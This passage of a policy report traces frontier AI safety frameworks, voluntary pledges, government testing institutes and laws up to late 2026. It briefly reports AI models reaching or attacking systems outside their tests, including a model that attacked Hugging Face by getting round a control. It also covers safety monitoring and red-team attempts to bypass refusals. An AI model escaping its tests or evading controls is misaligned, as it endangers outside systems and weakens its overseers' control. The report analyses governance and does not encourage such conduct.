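| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see complete Risk Reports |

Several of these changes relaxed a requirement that had just become inconvenient, though not all of them weakened the policy (version 3.2, for example, gave the trust new powers). In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and had left out some basic elicitation techniques, and it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that a short deadline produced rushed and therefore worse tests, which may well be true.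 In May 2025, the month it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to keep out.

Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, the company has instead kept one list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take but says it cannot promise to take alone.

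Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals such as keeping central records of all its important AI development and searching them for signs of sabotage. It publicly grades its own progress but does not treat the goals as binding. It also introduced Risk Reports, which have been the most useful addition.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected, as the biology tests showed. Governments had not responded as it had hoped, since American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might not be able to put the safeguards for later levels in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security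 agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic tried to write thresholds as clear as the forecasting indicators Dafoe wanted, but after two years it still could not say whether its models had crossed them.

Its main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. An executive told *TIME*, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

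GovAI's researchers were cautiously sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They preferred honesty about a company's limits to promises it would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also pointed out that the new reports still depended largely on what Anthropic chose to say about itself.

Anthropic retained some promises to delay but made them conditional on what its rivals do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its own highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could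 copy at little expense, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover the most dangerous case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer safety precautions as its lead shrinks, so a promise to delay would help most when the lead is small. Anthropic's promise to delay as leader applies only when its lead is large and it has little to lose by delaying.

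Evidence that *all* rivals are safe is also hard to get. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of demonstrating good precautions, the chance that all four would do so would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With eight competitors, it would be about 17%.

Both promises also apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore reach either weapons threshold without triggering any commitment to stop. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. The company still describes the safeguards it plans for biological weapons, but it no longer promises to stop if they fall short.

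### The thresholds that moved

Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model used to reach this threshold if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Since version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

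The new wording made a difference within three months. In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it difficult to deny that they might have crossed the threshold. The change probably had little immediate effect on Anthropic's safeguards, because the company only planned to extend its existing protections to more kinds of biological request. But a company that crosses a threshold must discuss in its Risk Report whether it meets the matching industry-wide standard, which here would probably include security against well-resourced attackers.

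Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a company to move the line if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases so far. But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because people under pressure to release a model will always find reasons to make an exception.

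Anthropic has had similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Making researchers twice as productive might not double the rate, because progress may also depend on other things, such as the supply of chips.

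In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI dramatically sped up research but something else slowed it enough to leave the overall rate unchanged. This fits the aim of detecting runaway progress, but it also means a company could hand much of its research to AI without crossing the threshold. The definition needed two revisions in five months, which leaves outsiders with little they can enforce.

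Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check a draft of the August report against internal records. According to the model's review, the section it examined was largely faithful, but one part was more reassuring than the evidence justified, and Anthropic had removed an informative incident. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to demand an outside review.

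### OpenAI reaches its highest level

The hardest test of OpenAI's framework came on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), this led OpenAI to pause part of its AI development over safety for the first time.

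The threshold was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also wanted to secure its research computers before continuing, after the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release, and a longer halt to its largest planned run. OpenAI also began to monitor its models much more closely during training. This monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

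OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In testing, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters had to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

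This is the best evidence that a safety framework can restrain a company. OpenAI had named the condition in advance, announced that it might have been met, and accepted a delay to a valuable product, although nobody could have forced it to. But OpenAI also judged the test results, chose the safeguards and decided when they were sufficient, all within 25 days and without having to convince anyone outside the company that 91.5% was high enough.

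OpenAI then began to replace the rules it had just applied. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

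Early frameworks dealt mainly with release, so a stricter framework for training would close a gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. Until it publishes that framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a model like Astra would face a stricter or looser test.

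### A race to the top?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that behaves responsibly can lead others to do the same, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This is his answer to the charge that companies write their own rules and assess their own compliance. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. Amodei admits that this method works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

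The early history of the frameworks partly supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and some companies copied its biological filters. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But imitation was not the only cause, because governments also asked companies for frameworks at the Seoul summit.

Weaker promises can spread in the same way. Once OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards depend partly on competitors, Anthropic had less reason to make unconditional commitments, and now that it has weakened its own, the others have less reason to keep theirs. Nobody has shown that one company's revision caused another's. Still, competition for staff and reputation probably rewards visible practices, such as publishing a report, more than a promise to stop that a company may never have to keep.

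The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Five months later, it nevertheless slowed down alone. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a report that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and said it would wait 14 days before using a new model for research into making models more capable.

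These steps are some evidence that a company may accept a delay that no law requires. They are weaker evidence that the safety frameworks are firm, because Amodei presented them as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wanted, not as the result of a model crossing a threshold. Anthropic can therefore end them at any time without breaking a rule.

It is also unclear how much the restraint hurt Anthropic. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that caution would protect Anthropic's reputation, or just expected the delay to be short. Either explanation would help Amodei's case, because a practice that does a company little harm is easier for rivals to copy. By early December it was too soon to know whether any rivals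 would copy it.

A pause in general release still lets Anthropic use its strongest models internally, where they can speed up the development of their successors. The 14-day wait addresses this danger directly, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for a law. METR's staff inside the company could probably notice if Anthropic ignored the wait, but they would have no power to enforce it.

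## Voluntary pledges and government testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

Governments pushed companies to publish safety frameworks, but most had no law that could require it. From 2023 they asked companies for public promises and founded institutes that tested models with the companies' permission. Governments could arrange such promises in weeks, whereas laws took years. Companies kept their promises unevenly, and in September 2026 the American government responded to a run of serious AI incidents with another set of promises.

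### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Later that month thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

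Few governments had laws ready. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before chatbots of this kind existed, and did not finish it until 2024. The US Congress was not close to passing a comprehensive bill. Officials also depended on the companies to tell them what unreleased models could do.

A voluntary pledge avoided most of the difficulties of passing a law, because it needed no vote and the companies could help write it. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May 2023, and the White House announced a set of promises eleven weeks later. Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 that lawmakers would react hurriedly to unpleasant surprises from AI. Washington did react hurriedly, but it secured promises from companies before it passed any law.

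### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments meant to ensure their products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

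Two of the eight promises concerned safety. In the first, companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself or to help with cyberattacks or biological, chemical and radiological weapons. This list overlaps heavily with the one Shevlane and his co-authors published two months earlier. In the second, companies promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments.

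Two more pledges concerned security. Companies would protect unreleased model weights, partly by watching for theft by their own employees, and would reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four concerned public trust. Companies would mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, research harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

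The companies did not say how much testing was enough, or what result would stop a release. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore have released an untested model that was slightly weaker overall but unusually good at chemistry without breaking its pledge. In September the White House changed the wording for the new signatories to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. All the companies said they intended to keep their pledges until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

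### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Shortly beforehand, it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and several did. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the summit's main document, the Bletchley Declaration.

The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to develop policies that matched those risks, including more transparency from companies, better measurements and tools for testing. Each country could choose its own approach, and the agreement required nothing of companies. In a separate session without China, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test models before release. This agreement was not legally binding either, but it gave the new British institute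 a basis for requesting access to models.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a more exact promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. This group was much broader than the White House's list, with companies from Asia, Europe, North America and the Middle East, including one from China, Zhipu.

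Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for meeting these commitments and to be open about how outsiders, such as governments, took part in assessing risk.

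The Seoul commitments were the closest governments had come to asking for the full combination of tests, thresholds and a decision to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody defined "severe" or "intolerable". Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its central promise seems hard to reconcile with those commitments, though a company that sets its own thresholds can usually argue that it has not crossed one.

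The Washington Times (2024) noted that the agreements in Seoul were not binding. The leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea also agreed there to create more AI safety institutes.

### Testing by permission

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched at Bletchley, grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, far more than most academic AI safety groups. The American institute opened at about the same time inside NIST, the standards agency that Whittlestone and Clark had taken as their model. It was much smaller, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024.

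Neither institute could order a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. The British government said from the start that its institute was not a regulator. At Bletchley, companies had discussed giving early access to their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading ones had not let the British institute test models before release.

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models for study before and after release. The British and American institutes had agreed in April to work together, and that autumn they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1.

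In a joint test, the company gives both institutes access to a near-final version of the model. The institutes divide up the subjects, which for Claude were biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. Their staff question the model, give it tools and longer tasks, and try to get round its refusals. They run the same tasks on older models for comparison. They report to the company before release and publish a summary afterwards. The institutes described their 2024 results as preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

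A company has no legal duty to act on an institute's test results. If testers find a reliable way past a model's biological safeguards a week before launch, the company can repair the fault, delay the launch or go ahead. The institute's only real sanctions are publicity and the loss of its goodwill. Publicity can also hurt the institute, since a company that feels badly treated can offer less access next time. When the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI still decided whether to release it.

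In November 2024 the United States brought the growing network of institutes together to work on testing models, assessing risks and handling synthetic content. The network is fairly close to Dafoe's standards agency, but he had imagined governments setting standards for each other, whereas the institutes' main problem has been getting access to private companies.

### A short-lived order and two new names

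President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, according to Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* The order added a legal duty. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies training very large models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests.

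Until officials set a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the general threshold. The amount of computation is easy to check before training starts, but it is a weak predictor of what the model will be able to do.

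The order required companies to disclose test results but did not make release depend on good ones. It also told NIST to write guidance on testing. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finalized it, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump had no need to repeal the voluntary commitments of 2023, which remained in place.

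Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 had given the American institute a larger role. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing and required it to examine at least two frontier models within 180 days. For tests that required classified information, the National Security Agency would cover cyberattacks and the Department of Energy would cover nuclear and radiological risks. This brought model testing closer to the national security state that Dafoe had written about, but the companies' participation remained voluntary.

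In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship. The centre would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that it considered burdensome for American companies.

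The new names changed the politics of the institutes more than their methods. Both had tested for biological and cyber risks before 2025 and continued to do so, still with the companies' agreement. The American one did take on a more openly national purpose, which may make it harder for other countries to treat its results as neutral. (An executive order of June 2026 later asked companies to give the American government early access to their best models.)

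### How well the companies kept their word

No one in government was responsible for checking whether companies kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, quoting the original wording for each, and gave each of 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on every one.

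A company got a 1 only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. They read the main documents themselves and used an AI search tool to look for others. Two of them scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, IBM scored 53%, and Nvidia and Salesforce each scored 50%. The other seven companies scored below 50%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

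The differences between the promises were even larger:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that made no such content received full marks; the eight that did averaged 84% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team |
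| Share information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Attack models to find dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list; six companies scored zero |
| Help with great social problems | 35% | No company met the part about helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
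| Protect model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

(The study also gives the last average as 17%, because its text and its table disagree about Palantir.)

The 35% result for red-teaming matters most for governance by testing, because red-teaming is the promise closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Six signatories published no satisfactory evidence that they had kept any part of it. But some of them did little model development of their own, and the White House had asked essentially the same things of a chip maker, a data-labelling firm and OpenAI.

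These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and her co-authors answer that some companies had disclosed something about security without obvious harm, so others could too. They scored generously in other respects, giving Meta its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

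The wording of the promises also made them hard to judge. Even after working out criteria that the White House had not supplied, the two scorers initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%). If each had given a 1 at random about 53% of the time, they would still have agreed on about half, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A company and a critic who read the same promise could easily disagree in good faith about whether the company had kept it.

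The study cannot show that the pledges changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. Wang and her co-authors suspect the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the promises better. If so, the White House mostly obtained a public record of what the leading companies already did or planned to do.

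They recommended that future pledges define success precisely, suit the kind of company signing them, and let the public check the results, for example through a report after six months.

### The accord of September 2026

The next major American pledge followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached or attacked systems outside their tests. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner. About a week later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.)

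Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Elon Musk for xAI (some reports list SpaceX instead). Five of the six companies had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but did not sign this time.

The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. The companies agreed to four layers of control and audit:

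1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of the controls.
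4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and saying they understood that they had to do it. Earlier that day, he had promised that the government would not limit the technology's development.

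Trump also expected the companies to police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). They have a motive, because one company's disaster could damage them all. The accord gives them regular meetings but no right to inspect a rival, so they would probably learn of a serious failure from the press or from the rival itself.

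### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| Subject | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers in models | Staff and outside experts attack models before major releases | Controls monitor models throughout training and deployment |
| Risks named | Biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-copying, control of physical systems, harms to society | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack without permission |
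| Outside checks | Experts help to test models; outsiders earn rewards for reporting flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Responsibility inside the company | Empower trust and safety teams | A team checks the controls and a board committee oversees everyone |
| Sharing information | Work towards sharing with companies and governments | Companies meet to agree on standards |
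| Theft of model weights | Limit access and watch for insiders | Not among the four layers |
| Reports to the public | Publish capabilities, limits and safety tests | Reports go to the board committee |
| Marking AI-generated content, and wider social benefits | Included | Not among the four layers |
| Relation to law | Intended to last until regulation replaces them | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |
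| Penalty | None | None |

The accord is stronger on how a company supervises itself. Its second and fourth layers directly address the weak internal oversight that Stelling and colleagues had found in the companies' frameworks. In 2023 outside experts looked for flaws in a model, but under the accord an independent auditor should check whether the company's whole system of controls works. Brundage and his co-authors had proposed such audits in 2020. The attention to training is another improvement, because several of the incidents of 2026 happened before release.

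But an auditor can discover a serious failure, report it to the board committee and fully comply with the accord without anyone outside the company, including the government, hearing about it. The accord therefore goes against the advice of Wang and her co-authors to make promises checkable. It follows their advice on choosing signatories somewhat better, since it covers fewer companies and most of them train leading models.

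Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. For example, they had controls meant to stop models from reaching outside systems, although the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had got round one. The embedded evaluators who joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the following weeks may well count as the independent evaluators the accord requires.

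The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

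Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they still cannot tell whether the auditor will see anything important. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government has assigned the follow-up to a group chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, but the pledges remain voluntary.

### For and against pledges

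The clearest advantage of voluntary pledges is speed. The accord took about a week from idea to signature, and the White House commitments took less than three months from the first meeting. A pledge can also be easier to adapt than a law when models change every few months. Wang and her co-authors add that pledges let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal, instead of concentrating on what protects them in court.

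Pledges also gave governments access to frontier models, and governments could not have demanded this access. The British and American institutes learned how to test the models by working on them, and could not have learned this from published research alone. Governments will need people with this experience if they later make testing compulsory.

Lawmakers can then borrow whatever has worked. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as a start. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, was more satisfied, presenting the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day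 of accelerating ambition*.

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the pact still leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The record of the 2023 commitments supports him. Vague promises let companies do very different amounts, and no official asked those that did little to explain why. A pledge can also make the public think a company has changed when it has not.

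Askell and her co-authors' reasoning helps to explain when a pledge might work. In the earlier example of two rival companies, a promise alone changes nothing because cutting corners is always more profitable. Once lawsuits and lost customers reduce that profit, a company does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. A pledge that raises this estimate from 40% to 60% would then change the company's decision. Promises can therefore strengthen the effect of legal liability, but they are a poor replacement for it.

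Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the harm (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord changes none of these directly. Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

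Critics also fear, with some reason, that pledges delay laws by letting politicians say they have acted. The companies had presented the 2023 commitments as a bridge to regulation, yet three years later the White House arranged another voluntary agreement while Trump still opposed federal legislation. But the pledges may not have caused the delay. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Without the new agreement, the six companies might well have faced no new federal demands in 2026.

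## What governments made compulsory, and whether the state is taking control

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the most capable AI models, but California, New York and the European Union had passed laws that borrowed heavily from companies' own safety frameworks. The American executive branch intervened without a new statute. In June 2026 it asked companies for early access to their best models, and ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its best models. According to a press report in December, it also asked two companies to pause a line of research.

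### Four laws

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Write a safety protocol, test the model, be able to shut it down, and withhold it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Outside auditors every year; the attorney general | 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for a repeat |
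| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Companies with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (in force from January 2027) | Broadly the same companies as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
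| AI Act, European Union (duties since August 2025) | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 1047 would have imposed the strictest duties of the four. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, less than five months after Anthropic published the first safety framework. The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A court, and not only the developer, could have decided whether the risk of such harm was unreasonable, as courts do in lawsuits over faulty products.

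OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted Congress to address the issue. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection has some merit, but the law Newsom signed a year later used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempted companies with lower revenue, so he seems to have objected at least as much to the bill's duties as to its choice of models.

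In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a study of what California should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Companies would publish more about how they test and protect their models, whistleblowers and outside evaluators would have legal protection, and the state would collect reports of harmful incidents. The report took no position on any particular bill. Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield and a researcher from GovAI reviewed a draft, so some of the people who had written about audits and private regulators before 2021 had a small part in preparing the law.

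### Publish a framework, then follow it

SB 53 made safety frameworks a legal requirement. A company must describe how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities and which precautions it will take when a model passes a threshold. The dangers the law names include cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that evade their developer's control (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Companies normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

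New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's and signed it in December.

Both states left the most important choices to the companies. Each company still sets its own thresholds, and under SB 53 it can loosen them if it publishes the revised framework within 30 days and gives its reasons. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it could drop the policy's central promise in February 2026 without breaking the law. A company now risks a fine if it ignores its published framework or lies about its compliance. But that risk gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework as vague as many of those that Stelling and her co-authors examined.

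The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading labs. Even for the cheapest model it covered, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

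Trump signed an executive order against differing state AI laws in December 2025. Zhang and co-authors point out that such an order generally cannot override these laws without an act of Congress.

### The European Union's version

The AI Act states the duties of companies with the most capable models in a few lines. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

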